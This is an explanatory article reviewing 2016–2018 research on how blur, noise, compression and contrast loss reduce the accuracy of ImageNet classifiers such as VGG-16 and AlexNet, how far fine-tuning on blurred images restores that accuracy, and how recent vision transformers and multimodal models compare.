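# Image quality degradation and deep network accuracy: the studies of 2016–2018 that preceded ImageNet-C

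## Image degradations, classifiers and how accuracy loss is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one category from a fixed list. Since 2012 the most accurate classifiers have been deep neural networks, which learn from large collections of labelled photographs, most of them sharp and well exposed. Cameras on phones, cars and lamp posts often take worse ones. Between 2016 and 2018 several research groups measured how blur, noise, compression and low contrast affect a network's accuracy, and whether training on such images recovers the lost accuracy. Most of their work came before ImageNet-C, a benchmark of degraded photographs first posted in July 2018.

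Here, a degradation is a change that lowers image quality without changing what the image shows. A clean image is one from the original dataset with no degradation added.

### Networks, photographs and accuracy

The network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255. Layers of neurons process these numbers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function to the result. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights across the whole image, so an edge triggers the same response wherever it appears. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the mismatch between the network's outputs and the correct labels. The last step, the softmax, converts the final scores into one number per class, which together sum to one. Researchers read each number as the network's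 confidence in that class.

Most of the studies use the version of ImageNet made for an annual contest that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a dataset with 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers withheld the test labels, so researchers usually test on the validation images. The organisers gathered candidate photographs through Flickr and search engines and paid crowd workers to check that each one showed the named object. A manual check of 1,500 test images found five labelling errors. The classes are narrow, and 120 of them are dog breeds, so a degradation that removes the texture of fur could prevent a network from identifying the breed even when the image still clearly shows a dog.

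ImageNet's photographs are biased toward good quality. *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich, 2016) points out that people chose to upload them, often after taking several shots of the same thing and keeping the best. The test photographs come from the same sources as the training photographs, so a score on ImageNet measures accuracy only on good pictures.

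Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose correct label is the network's first guess, and top-5 accuracy is the share whose correct label is among its first five. The contest ranked entries by top-5 error (100% minus top-5 accuracy), as *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) records. Top-5 is usually justified, as in Dodge and Karam's *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (2016), because many photographs contain several objects but carry one label, and a network that names a different object first has not really made a mistake. Random guessing over 1,000 classes scores 0.1% on top-1 and 0.5% on top-5, and it scores higher with fewer classes. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) groups ImageNet classes into 16 everyday categories, for which guessing scores 6.25%, so its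 percentages are not directly comparable with those of the 1,000-class studies.

Four network designs recur in these studies. AlexNet won the contest in 2012 with a top-5 error of 16.4%, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). It has five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and about 61 million weights. VGG-16 (2014) has a similar design, with 13 convolutional layers and 138 million weights. GoogLeNet, which beat the VGG team that year (6.7% error against 7.3%), applies filters of different sizes in parallel and has only 7 million weights. ResNet (2015) cut the error to 3.57%. It adds shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer, which made much deeper networks trainable. On the stricter top-1 measure, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) lists clean-image errors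 of 43.5% for AlexNet and 23.9% for the 50-layer ResNet.

### Noise, and how to compare noise settings

Additive noise changes each pixel by a random amount. If x is the clean value and y the degraded one, then

y = x + n,

with a fresh draw of n for every pixel. Software then clips anything below 0 or above 255. For Gaussian noise, n comes from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. It is a common stand-in for a cheap sensor, and Dodge and Karam draw it separately for each colour. For uniform noise, every value of n between −w and w is equally likely. Salt-and-pepper noise works differently, since it discards the old value: with probability p a pixel turns black or white, and otherwise it stays as it was.

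The severity of a degradation is its strength setting. Authors report the severity of noise on different scales. Some give the standard deviation σ of Gaussian noise on a 0–255 scale, and others give the half-width w of uniform noise on a 0–1 scale. Dividing σ by 255 converts it to the 0–1 scale, so a σ of 50 becomes 0.196 and a σ of 100 becomes 0.392. The variance of uniform noise is the square of its full width divided by 12, or (2w)²/12 = w²/3, so its standard deviation is w/√3. Uniform noise with w = 0.34 therefore has the same standard deviation as Gaussian noise with σ = 50.

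Clipping and image contrast both complicate the conversion. Clipping trims strong noise, so its actual spread is somewhat below the nominal one. Geirhos and colleagues add uniform noise only after turning the image grey and cutting its contrast to 30%. Ignoring clipping, a width of 0.34 on such an image hides the object about as much as a width of 1.13 would at full contrast. Converting the noise width without accounting for contrast therefore understates the severity of their noise by a factor of more than three.

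Salt-and-pepper noise has no single equivalent Gaussian σ, because the size of the change depends on the pixel being replaced. A mid-grey pixel on the 0–1 scale always changes by 0.5 when replaced, so if p is the probability of replacement, the root-mean-square change is 0.5√p, or about 0.22 when p is 20%. Even then the comparison is loose, because four in five pixels are unchanged, whereas Gaussian noise alters nearly all of them.

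### Blur, contrast loss and compression

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The table of weights is the kernel k, the weights add up to one, and the operation is a convolution:

y(i, j) = Σ k(u, v) · x(i − u, j − v),

where the sum runs over all positions (u, v) in the kernel. The shape of the kernel decides the kind of blur. In a Gaussian kernel the weights fall off smoothly from the centre, in proportion to exp(−(u² + v²)/2σ²). A disk with equal weights inside radius r imitates a lens out of focus, because a point of light then spreads into an image of the lens opening. A straight line of equal weights imitates steady motion in one direction. For camera shake, Vasiljevic and colleagues generate random curved paths on a small grid, with brightness varying along the path, as if a hand had trembled while the shutter was open.

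Disk and Gaussian blurs can also be compared by their standard deviations. A disk of radius r has a standard deviation of r/2 along each axis, so a radius of 8 pixels spreads light about as far as a Gaussian with σ = 4. Resizing a blurred image changes the blur's size in pixels, so Vasiljevic and colleagues resize every image to 384 pixels on its shorter side before blurring it. If the network then receives the image at 256 pixels, a radius of 8 pixels shrinks to about 5.3.

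Contrast loss blends the image with a uniform grey g:

y = αx + (1 − α)g.

The image is unchanged at α = 1 and uniformly grey at α = 0. Values in between multiply every difference between two pixels by α. Moderate settings lose little information, since scaling the differences back up would nearly restore the image. Much more is lost at 1% contrast, the lowest level in the experiments of Geirhos and colleagues, because rounding to whole numbers reduces the 256 possible brightness levels to three or four.

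JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. A discrete cosine transform rewrites each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard, with a coefficient for each. The encoder then divides every coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. With a step of 16, a coefficient of 37 is decoded as 32, and one of 7 as zero. The steps are generally larger for fine patterns, so fine detail is lost first. A lower quality setting makes all the steps larger, and at very low quality the borders between blocks become visible.

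Dodge and Karam also test JPEG2000, a later format that uses wavelets instead of JPEG's small blocks. They set its severity by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is 20 · log₁₀(255/e) decibels, where e is the root-mean-square error per pixel. At their harshest setting, 20 decibels, e is 25.5 on the 0–255 scale, or 0.1 on the 0–1 scale. This error is no larger than that of mild noise, though it falls in different places in the image.

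Blur and compression remove fine detail, though compression also adds some false edges. Noise adds fine detail that was never in the scene, and contrast loss mostly leaves the detail in place but makes it faint. There is no strong reason to expect a network that copes with missing detail to cope with false detail.

### The basic experiment, fine-tuning and transfer

The standard experiment uses a pre-trained network with the weights it learned on mostly clean images. The researcher applies one degradation to a set of test images at a low severity, records the network's accuracy, and repeats this with the same images at higher severities. Plotting accuracy against severity gives a curve that starts at the clean accuracy and falls towards the accuracy of random guessing. The severity at which the curve bends is often more informative than the size of the fall, since almost any network fails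 at a high enough severity. Sampling error is small in these studies. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is half a percentage point.

Some authors condense the curve into one number, the area under the accuracy curve (AUC), which is accuracy averaged over all severities and scaled so that 1.00 means the network classifies every image correctly at every severity. The AUC depends on which severities the researcher chose. For example, adding two settings at the end of the range that are too severe for any network to handle well lowers every network's AUC.

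Accuracy can fall on degraded images for at least two reasons. The image may no longer contain the information needed to name the object, or the information may still be there but the network never learned to use it. Fine-tuning, which here means training a pre-trained network further on degraded images, helps to distinguish the two. If accuracy recovers, the images still contained the information. Vasiljevic and colleagues fine-tune with only three passes through the training images, whereas training from scratch can take a hundred.

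Recovery on the degradation in the training data may not extend to others. In this literature, transfer means that training on one degradation improves accuracy on another that was not in the training data. Transfer can also be negative, when training on one degradation makes accuracy on another worse. A transfer matrix is a table of the results, with the training degradation on one axis and the test degradation on the other. Transfer matters in practice because nobody can list in advance every way a camera will degrade a picture. The older term "transfer learning" means reusing a network's learned features for a new task, such as reading medical scans. Geirhos and colleagues keep the two apart because transfer learning still allows plenty of training on the new task.

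This work is separate from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered by a tiny, carefully computed amount so that a particular network gets them wrong. For a classifier f, an image x with label y and a set C of degradations, Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to degradation as the average over c in C of the probability that f(c(x)) = y. They define adversarial robustness as the minimum of the probability that f(x + δ) = y, over all changes δ smaller than some limit b. The first measures average performance under degradations from sources such as weather, lenses and sensors, which don't depend on the network, while the second measures the worst case, in which an opponent tailors the change to the network. Adversarial changes can be invisible to people, whereas the degradations above are usually easy to see. Dodge and Karam justify studying ordinary degradations by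 saying that adversarial noise is unlikely to occur in practice.

### Precursors of 2015 and early 2016

Degraded test sets existed before anyone ran the experiment at the scale of ImageNet. In *Learning Sparse Feature Representations using Probabilistic Quadtrees and Deep Belief Nets*, Basu, Karki and colleagues (2015) introduced n-MNIST, three degraded copies of MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. According to their notes to the data, *The n-MNIST handwritten digit dataset*, one copy has Gaussian noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 9.5, another has motion blur 5 pixels long at an angle of 15 degrees, and the third has halved contrast and noise at a ratio of 12. Each copy has 60,000 training and 10,000 test digits, all degraded in the same way, so the set is better suited to training and testing on one degradation than to studying transfer.

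The baseline was a deep belief network, an older design that learns one layer at a time. Its best test error was 1.86% on clean digits and 3.50% on blurred ones. With noise, its errors ranged from 32% to 91%, while guessing among ten digits would give 90%. They also varied erratically with network size, from 90.31% with 350 neurons per layer to 32.26% with 450 and 69.68% with 500. This looks more like failed training than unreadable digits, and results from the paper's own method support this reading. That method divides the image into squares, splits them further only where brightness varies enough, and feeds the result to the same kind of network. Its best error under noise was 9.93%. The results on the low-contrast copy are hard to interpret because its noise is also milder. The smallest baseline network had an error of 10.21% on that copy, against 89.95% on noise alone.

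Karam and Zhu (2015), in *Quality labeled faces in the wild (QLFW)*, did something similar for faces. They took photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a widely used face recognition test, and applied JPEG, JPEG2000, white noise, Gaussian blur and contrast change at several levels. Human volunteers rated the quality of the results and tried to recognise the people in them. The paper did not test any face recognition system, as Dodge and Karam remark. Lina Karam co-wrote both works, and the 2016 ImageNet study used almost the same five types of degradation. Image quality remained a problem for face recognition. Knoche, Hörman and Rigoll (2021) built another variant of the same face dataset and criticised low-resolution tests for still relying on arbitrary and unrealistic rescaling.

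The third precursor, *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision* (Ullman, Assif and colleagues, 2016), compared people with machines. The researchers cropped photographs or lowered their resolution step by step until more than half of the human viewers could no longer name the object. The smallest recognisable crop is the last one before that point, and one further small reduction sharply lowers human recognition. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* restates the result as a "recognition gap", the share of correct answers on the smallest recognisable crop minus the share on the largest unrecognisable one. The gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for computer models, with a wide spread of 0.24 across the models. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision relies on features the models lack.

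The gap is weak evidence for this claim, though the claim may be right. The crops were selected by where people failed to recognize them, so a steep drop in human accuracy at those crops was guaranteed, while a network's accuracy could drop steeply at some other size. The crops also combine blur, which Dodge and Karam attribute to the tiny regions they come from, with the loss of their surroundings. Dodge and Karam instead blurred the whole photograph, which keeps the surroundings and varies only the image quality.

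## Four ImageNet networks under blur, noise, contrast loss and compression (Dodge and Karam, 2016)

Dodge and Karam, at Arizona State University, tested four networks on ImageNet images under five types of degradation. They wanted to know how severe a degradation must be before accuracy begins to fall, and whether a network's design makes much difference. They presented the work at a 2016 conference on multimedia quality and called it the first large-scale evaluation of its kind.

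### Networks, images and settings

The four pre-trained networks came from the library of Caffe, a software package for neural networks. Caffe Reference is a version of AlexNet. VGG-CNN-S, which has 102 million weights, has the same layout but smaller filters in the first layer (7 × 7 pixels instead of 11 × 11). VGG-16 and GoogLeNet are deeper. The training of Caffe Reference and GoogLeNet included small random colour changes to the images.

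Dodge and Karam tested the networks on 10,000 of the 50,000 validation images, choosing ten at random from each of the 1,000 classes. Using a subset is a minor weakness, because the sampling error is small at that size and all four networks were given the same images.

| Degradation | Severities | Where accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | standard deviation 1 to 9 pixels, in steps of 1 | large loss at moderate settings |
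| Gaussian noise | standard deviation 10 to 100, in steps of 10 | large loss; below 20% on average at 90 |
| JPEG | quality 20 down to 2, in steps of 2 | below quality 10 |
| JPEG2000 | 40 down to 20 decibels, in steps of 2 | below 30 decibels |
| Contrast loss | blending factor 1 down to 0, in steps of 0.1 | fair tolerance |

That makes 51 settings, or about half a million test images for each network. The JPEG range starts at 20 because a preliminary test showed no significant loss between quality 100 and 20.

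Dodge and Karam cut the blur kernel off at a window four standard deviations wide. This removes the tails, so the actual standard deviation is about 12% below the nominal one. They do not report the image size at which they applied the blur, so a setting of 4 pixels in their study may not produce the same blur as 4 pixels in another.

### How much accuracy the networks lost

All four networks lost accuracy steeply under blur and noise. In one example, VGG-16 correctly labelled a photograph "Persian cat", but labelled it "toy poodle" after a blur of 2 pixels and "chow-chow" after noise was added. The caption gives the noise a variance of 50, or a standard deviation of about 7. If the caption is correct, this noise was milder than any in the main experiment. The softmax value for the correct class also fell as image quality dropped, so a network's confidence could fall even while its classification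 remained correct.

Dodge and Karam present their results as curves and give few numbers in the text. The best source for averages is a follow-up from the same laboratory, *DeepCorrect* (Borkar and Karam, 2017), which tested a pre-trained AlexNet at six blur settings from 1 to 6 pixels and six noise settings from 10 to 100. AlexNet's top-1 accuracy was 56.9% on clean images and averaged 23.1% under blur and 23.8% under noise. An 18-layer ResNet scored 69.1% on clean images and averaged 38.4% under blur and 32.6% under noise. These averages may be too high, because the caption of another table with the same AlexNet averages counts clean images as one of the severity levels. If that caption is right, AlexNet averaged only about 17% on the blurred images and 18% on the noisy ones.

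Dodge and Karam write that people can still easily recognise the objects at a noise setting of 90. This was their own impression, as they did not test any human viewers. The study therefore does not show how far people outperform the networks, or whether people also slow down or make mistakes at that level.

JPEG compression barely reduced accuracy until quality fell below about 10. The encoder may explain why the drop came so late. In LibJPEG, which Dodge and Karam used, the rounding steps below quality 50 grow in inverse proportion to the quality number. They double as quality falls from 20 to 10, then grow about fivefold from 10 to 2, apart from a cap on the largest. Dodge and Karam noted that an operator could therefore store images in much less space without hurting recognition. *Effects of Degradations on Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2018) repeated the test on six models and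 also found JPEG harmless down to quality 20. Below that, ResNet and MobileNet (a small network for phones) fell sharply, while VGG and Inception, GoogLeNet's successor, held up even near zero.

Compression appears less harmful than noise partly because of the ranges tested. At 30 decibels, where JPEG2000 compression begins to reduce accuracy, the typical error per pixel is about 8 grey levels out of 255, slightly less than in the mildest noise setting. Even at 20 decibels, the lowest quality tested, the error is smaller than in eight of the ten noise settings. The finding still holds in practice, because few people save photographs at such low quality. But the study does not show that a network tolerates a given amount of compression error better than the same amount of noise.

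The arithmetic of these networks may explain why they tolerate contrast loss, though Dodge and Karam offer no reason. Once the software has subtracted the average colour, contrast loss roughly multiplies the input by the blending factor α. The networks use a nonlinearity that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so scaling a neuron's inputs by α also scales its output by α, apart from the effect of the constant that each neuron adds. If all those constants were zero, contrast loss would shrink every class score by the same factor without changing their order, so the network would give the same answer with less confidence. Accuracy does eventually fall because the constants are not zero and AlexNet also has a normalisation step that breaks the proportion.

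VGG-16 was the most accurate and most resilient of the four networks under every degradation. Under noise, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet lost accuracy more slowly than the two shallower networks, and Dodge and Karam suggest that depth gave them more room to learn features that noise does not affect. The comparison cannot isolate depth, because the networks also differ in width, filter size and training. VGG-16 also did better than GoogLeNet despite having fewer convolutional layers (13, against 21 by Dodge and Karam's count). The 2018 re-test found VGG networks more resilient to noise than the other conventional designs, including a ResNet, so depth is probably not the main reason for their resilience.

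### What blur and noise change inside the network

To look for a mechanism, Dodge and Karam displayed how filters in VGG-16's first and last convolutional layers responded to the Persian cat photograph. Blur left the first-layer responses looking nearly the same but clearly changed the last-layer responses. Noise activated many first-layer filters. By the last layer the responses no longer looked noisy, but they differed a lot from those for the clean image. Dodge and Karam concluded that small early changes grow as they pass through the network.

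A simple filter that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour shows why the first-layer pictures look this way. Noise with standard deviation σ adds a random part with standard deviation σ√2 to the difference everywhere in the image. At σ = 50, even a blank wall produces differences of around 70 grey levels, so the filter responds strongly all over it. Blur doesn't change the response to the wall, but it weakens the response at edges. A blur of 2 pixels reduces the largest difference between neighbouring pixels across a perfectly sharp edge to about a fifth. Because most of a photograph is smooth, the response map looks much the same overall, even though the signal from fine edges has nearly gone. "Small changes" therefore describes the picture fairly but may understate the information lost.

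The displays cover one photograph and one network, and Dodge and Karam did not measure the size of the changes. Borkar and Karam ran AlexNet on degraded images, replaced one filter's output at a time with its output on the clean image, and ranked the filters by how much this raised accuracy over 5,000 images. Replacing only the top half of the outputs in any single layer recovered much of the lost accuracy. Replacing all of them would automatically restore clean accuracy, because the later layers receive no other input. In the first layer, the filters that mattered most under blur were mainly edge detectors that do not respond to colour. Under noise, they were a mixture of edge detectors and filters for patches of particular colours. So blur, like noise, begins to do damage in the first layer, even though the change looks slight there.

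One cause of the growth may be max pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small window. Dodge and Karam say it protects against noise in the filter responses, but Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, concluded the opposite for Gaussian noise. Suppose four neighbouring responses have the same true value and each carries independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. The largest will exceed the true value by about 1.03s on average, while their mean is unbiased and has a standard deviation of only s/2. When Kim and colleagues trained 50-layer ResNets on five small datasets, average pooling in the opening stage gave higher accuracy on noisy test images than max pooling for all five. The gain ranged from 0.7 points on bird species (26.1% to 26.8%) to 15.8 points on aircraft models (27.3% to 43.1%).

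### Does blur hurt because it removes texture?

Dodge and Karam also guessed that accuracy fell under blur because blur removes textures and the network "may be looking for specific textures". Their filter images do not test this guess, because they show only that responses changed, not which features the network needs to tell a cat from a poodle.

The idea became influential in 2019, when Robert Geirhos and five co-authors reported that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. They made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane covered in the surface pattern of clocks. People tended to name the object whose shape they saw, while the networks tended to name the one that supplied the texture.

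Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this reading. The texture in those pictures fills the background as well as the object, so it takes up more space than the shape, and it includes colour and pieces of outline. The human participants chose their answers from icons that showed silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. A forced choice also shows only which cue a network follows when the two conflict, and the network might still recognise ordinary photographs without that cue.

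Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time and measured the share of accuracy that remained, using 50 photographs in each of 16 everyday categories. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly spares edges, and suppressed shape by cutting the image into squares and shuffling them. A ResNet-50 with standard training kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and 83% after a shuffle of 9 large squares, but only 28% after a shuffle of 36 small ones. Twenty people kept 98% without texture and 76% after the 36-square shuffle. On this evidence, the network depends most on local shape, meaning the outlines of parts such as an ear or a wheel.

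The figure of 80% probably overstates how well the network copes without texture. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, the filter leaves about half the texture, and they chose mostly photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with the highest confidence. Distinguishing sixteen broad categories also takes less surface detail than distinguishing ImageNet's 1,000 narrow ones. Still, their measurements of the filters weaken the original inference. A Gaussian blur of 2 pixels kept about 35% of the texture in their test images and 66% of the shape, so a network that relied wholly on shape would lose accuracy under blur too. Texture loss likely explains part of the drop, especially for breeds and species, and the loss of small outlines is at least as plausible a cause of the rest.

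### Combined degradations and retraining

Dodge and Karam applied one degradation at a time, but a photograph taken indoors with a cheap phone is often blurred, noisy and compressed together. The separate curves do not predict the combined loss of accuracy. For instance, blur weakens the fine edges, and noise added afterward obscures what remains of them.

Dodge and Karam also left retraining for later. They called training on low-quality images the obvious remedy, but warned that it might reduce accuracy on clean images and would take longer. Their curves therefore don't measure how much of the lost accuracy training could recover. Vasiljevic and colleagues studied that question for blur in the same year.

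### The same degradations on models of 2025 and 2026

Image recognition has since moved to other designs. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and relates every patch to every other. A multimodal model passes the output of such a network to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirm Dodge and Karam's finding that noise and blur reduce accuracy far more than JPEG compression, though the losses are often much smaller.

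Kim and colleagues tested the effect of noise on 1,174 pre-trained models, using ImageNet. A large vision transformer's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 76.6% and a tiny one's from 75.5% to 40.3%, after similar training on a bigger image collection. Training first on the bigger collection also helped a mid-sized transformer, whose accuracy fell from 84.5% to 71.2%, compared with 79.2% to 62.2% when it was trained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) compared five transformers with five convolutional networks under blur. The transformers kept more of their accuracy over most of the range, and their lead grew as the blur made the categories harder to separate.

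Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, compared several kinds of degradation on one multimodal model. They applied degradations adapted from ImageNet-C's categories to the pictures in 11 question-answering tests. The table gives scores at the harshest setting for their baseline version of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba. The "digital" family in ImageNet-C includes JPEG compression and contrast loss.

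| Test | Clean | Noise | Blur | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench (general questions) | 83.1 | 54.7 | 60.2 | 63.5 |
| VQAv2 (everyday photographs) | 82.2 | 58.8 | 65.7 | 69.9 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 81.8 | 34.1 | 33.9 | 58.9 |
| OCRBench (reading text) | 82.3 | 31.7 | 19.9 | 47.0 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 83.0 | 23.4 | 22.7 | 45.2 |

Noise and blur lower this model's scores more than the digital family does on all 11 tests. The gap is widest when the answer depends on reading text, which makes sense because letters consist of fine strokes. The digital family combines JPEG with other corruptions, so the table doesn't show JPEG's separate effect.

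*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) did test JPEG separately, using 869 MMBench questions, nine open models from four families and 49 kinds of image change. At JPEG quality 20, the three Qwen3-VL models lost 0.31 points on average, or about three questions, and the three InternVL3.5 models lost 0.63. At its strongest setting, shot noise, which imitates the uneven arrival of light at a sensor, lowered the scores of the same two families by 5.1 and 12.4 points, and those of Google's Gemma 3 by 12.9. Saxena and colleagues stopped at quality 20, where Dodge and Karam began, so their result can't be compared with the collapse below 10.

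They give no separate figures for contrast loss, Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise, but their rankings put an upper limit on the harm from each. For the largest Qwen3-VL model, which scored 90.7% on clean images, the fifth most harmful of the graded changes lowered the score by 5.7 points at the strongest setting. None of the three was in the top five, even with contrast at 10% of the original, so each lowered the score by at most 5.7 points. The noise was mild by the standards of 2016, with a standard deviation of at most 25.5 on the 0–255 scale.

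These drops look small partly because multiple-choice questions can often be answered without the image. The nine models averaged about 41% with no image, so reducing an image to pure noise would lower their accuracy by about 47 points. Gemma's loss of 12.9 points is more than a quarter of that. Accuracy can drop more on tasks with finer categories. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL's top-1 accuracy on one dataset fell from 79.1% to 55.5% under the strongest blur, and to 57.2% when salt-and-pepper noise replaced 15% of the pixels. On another dataset, it fell only from 62.1% to 55.1% with blur and 56.8% with noise.

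Training data may explain some of the improvement since 2016. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) finds multimodal models fairly robust to many common degradations and presumes that their huge training collections already contain such images. If so, training on pictures collected from the web has given these models something like the retraining that Dodge and Karam left for later work. The 2025 paper then concentrates its tests on the degradations that still affected the models more, which were four types of noise, two types of blur, and snow.

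Some distortions that Dodge and Karam did not test proved more harmful than any they did. The most harmful in Saxena and colleagues' benchmark was a resampling operation, which lowered accuracy by 26 to 34 points at its strongest setting. Elastic distortion, which bends the image locally, came second. Even the mildest setting of glass blur, which displaces pixels over short distances as frosted glass does, lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, far more than the harshest JPEG compression did. Saxena and colleagues suspect that such changes disrupt the patches into which transformers divide the image. The results are also consistent with Burgert and colleagues' finding about local shape, since glass blur and elastic distortion both disturb small outlines.

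JPEG compression does reduce accuracy on some tasks. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) tested whether multimodal models can identify fonts and other properties of printed text, which often depend on the finest details of the letters. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 66.7% on clean images, the highest of the three models, but lost 17.3 points under blur and 10.2 under JPEG compression, which was tested down to quality 10. Mild compression raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 53.5% to 61.8%. The paper suggests that light compression smooths away fine noise that had caused errors.

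## Blur: how much accuracy is lost and how much fine-tuning restores (Vasiljevic and colleagues, 2016)

Dodge and Karam measured how much blur reduces accuracy but did not test whether training could restore it. Vasiljevic and colleagues, at the University of Chicago and TTI-Chicago, tested this, which helps to show whether blurred images still contain the information a classifier needs.

### The kernels and the size of the image

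Most of the experiments use VGG-16 and the full ImageNet validation set. For defocus, Vasiljevic and colleagues used disks with radii of 2, 4, 6 and 8 pixels. For steady motion, they used horizontal and vertical lines, one pixel wide and 4 or 8 pixels long. They also included two Gaussian blurs like those of Dodge and Karam. They applied a single kernel to the whole photograph, then rounded the resulting pixel values to whole numbers.

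ImageNet's photographs vary in size, so a blur disk of radius 8 would degrade a small image much more than a large one. The researchers therefore resized every image to 384 pixels before blurring it. They then resized the blurred image to another size, called the scale, before passing it to the network. This second resizing also shrinks or enlarges the blur. The table gives VGG-16's top-5 accuracy before any retraining.

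| Blur, applied at 384 pixels | Scale 128 | Scale 256 | Scale 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 76.1% | 90.9% | 90.8% |
| Disk, radius 2 | 74.8% | 88.1% | 85.4% |
| Disk, radius 4 | 68.5% | 81.5% | 66.9% |
| Disk, radius 6 | 61.0% | 72.7% | 40.6% |
| Disk, radius 8 | 53.3% | 61.0% | 22.5% |
| Horizontal line, length 8 | 70.7% | 83.3% | 71.5% |
| Gaussian, σ = 4 | 56.3% | 62.4% | 19.8% |
| Gaussian, σ = 8 | 30.2% | 17.4% | 3.4% |

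On the same photographs, blurred with a disk of radius 8, accuracy was 61.0% at scale 256 and 22.5% at scale 512. Enlarging a photograph removes no information, but it increases the disk's radius from about 5.3 pixels to 10.7, while the network's filters stay the same size.

Other cells in the table support this explanation. Radius 4 at scale 512 and radius 8 at scale 256 both give the network a blur disk of 5.3 pixels, and the accuracies are 66.9% and 61.0%. Radius 2 at scale 512 and radius 4 at scale 256 both give it a disk of 2.7 pixels, with accuracies of 85.4% and 81.5%. Blur measured in the network's input pixels predicts accuracy much better than the nominal radius. The remaining gap of four to six points probably arises because a larger nominal radius erases more of the object's detail.

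A blur setting therefore means very little without a resolution. At the same resolution, settings for different kernels can be compared well. For example, a Gaussian with σ = 4 has the same standard deviation as a disk of radius 8, and their accuracies differ by no more than about three points at every scale.

Shrinking the image is a poor remedy for blur. At scale 128, accuracy on clean images dropped to 76.1%, probably because objects were then smaller than in the training images. The smallest scale gave the best result only for the heaviest blur, the Gaussian with σ = 8.

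Averaging VGG-16's outputs at scales 256 and 512 was the standard way to get its best score, and it raised accuracy on clean images to 92.2%. At a blur radius of 8, however, the average reached only 51.4%, almost ten points below scale 256 alone. A ResNet tested at scale 256 fell from 92.9% on clean images to 66.1% at radius 8, so the newer design lost nearly as much as VGG-16.

### Wrong answers with low confidence

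The network's confidence fell along with its accuracy. Vasiljevic and colleagues measured this by the entropy of the softmax output,

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the number that the network assigns to class k. Entropy is zero when one class gets everything and about 6.9 when all 1,000 classes get equal shares. At scale 256 the average was 1.18 on clean images, 2.61 at radius 4 and 3.80 at radius 8. An entropy of 1.18 corresponds to a choice among roughly three equally likely classes, and 3.80 to a choice among about 45.

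Vasiljevic and colleagues found this encouraging, because a system could detect when its confidence is low and ask the user for another picture. Their cross-entropy figures support this view. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class, and it equals the average entropy when the network's confidence matches its accuracy. At radius 8 the cross-entropy was 3.87 and the average entropy was 3.80, so the network was on average about as unsure as it should have been. These results can still include a minority of confident mistakes, which a check for low confidence would miss.

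### Three passes of fine-tuning

For fine-tuning, the researchers started from the original weights and made three passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, was 0.001 for the first two passes and 0.0001 for the third. The software chose a blur at random for each image from a fixed set. In the main mixture, the options were no blur and disks of radius 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the network received about 770,000 images of each kind over the three passes.

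They also resized each image to 356, 384 or 410 pixels before blurring it, then shrank it by a fixed ratio. This varied the size of objects while keeping a given blur disk the same size in the network's input.

| VGG-16 | Clean | Radius 4 | Radius 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale 256, original | 90.9% | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Scale 256, fine-tuned on the mixture | 90.6% | 89.4% | 87.0% |
| Scale 512, original | 90.8% | 66.9% | 22.5% |
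| Scale 512, fine-tuned on the mixture | 87.9% | 86.0% | 81.5% |

At scale 256, blur of radius 8 had lowered the network's top-5 accuracy by 29.9 points, and fine-tuning restored 26.0 of them. Most of the information was evidently still in the blurred photographs. Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.3 points. The fine-tuned network remained 3.6 points less accurate at radius 8 than on clean images, and lost information can account for at most that gap, because better training might narrow it further. However, top-5 accuracy is a lenient measure of lost information, because a network that can no longer tell two breeds of terrier apart can list both.

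Fine-tuning also restored the network's confidence. Entropy at radius 8 fell from 3.80 to 1.66. Cross-entropy fell to 1.68, nearly the same value, so the network did not become overconfident on average.

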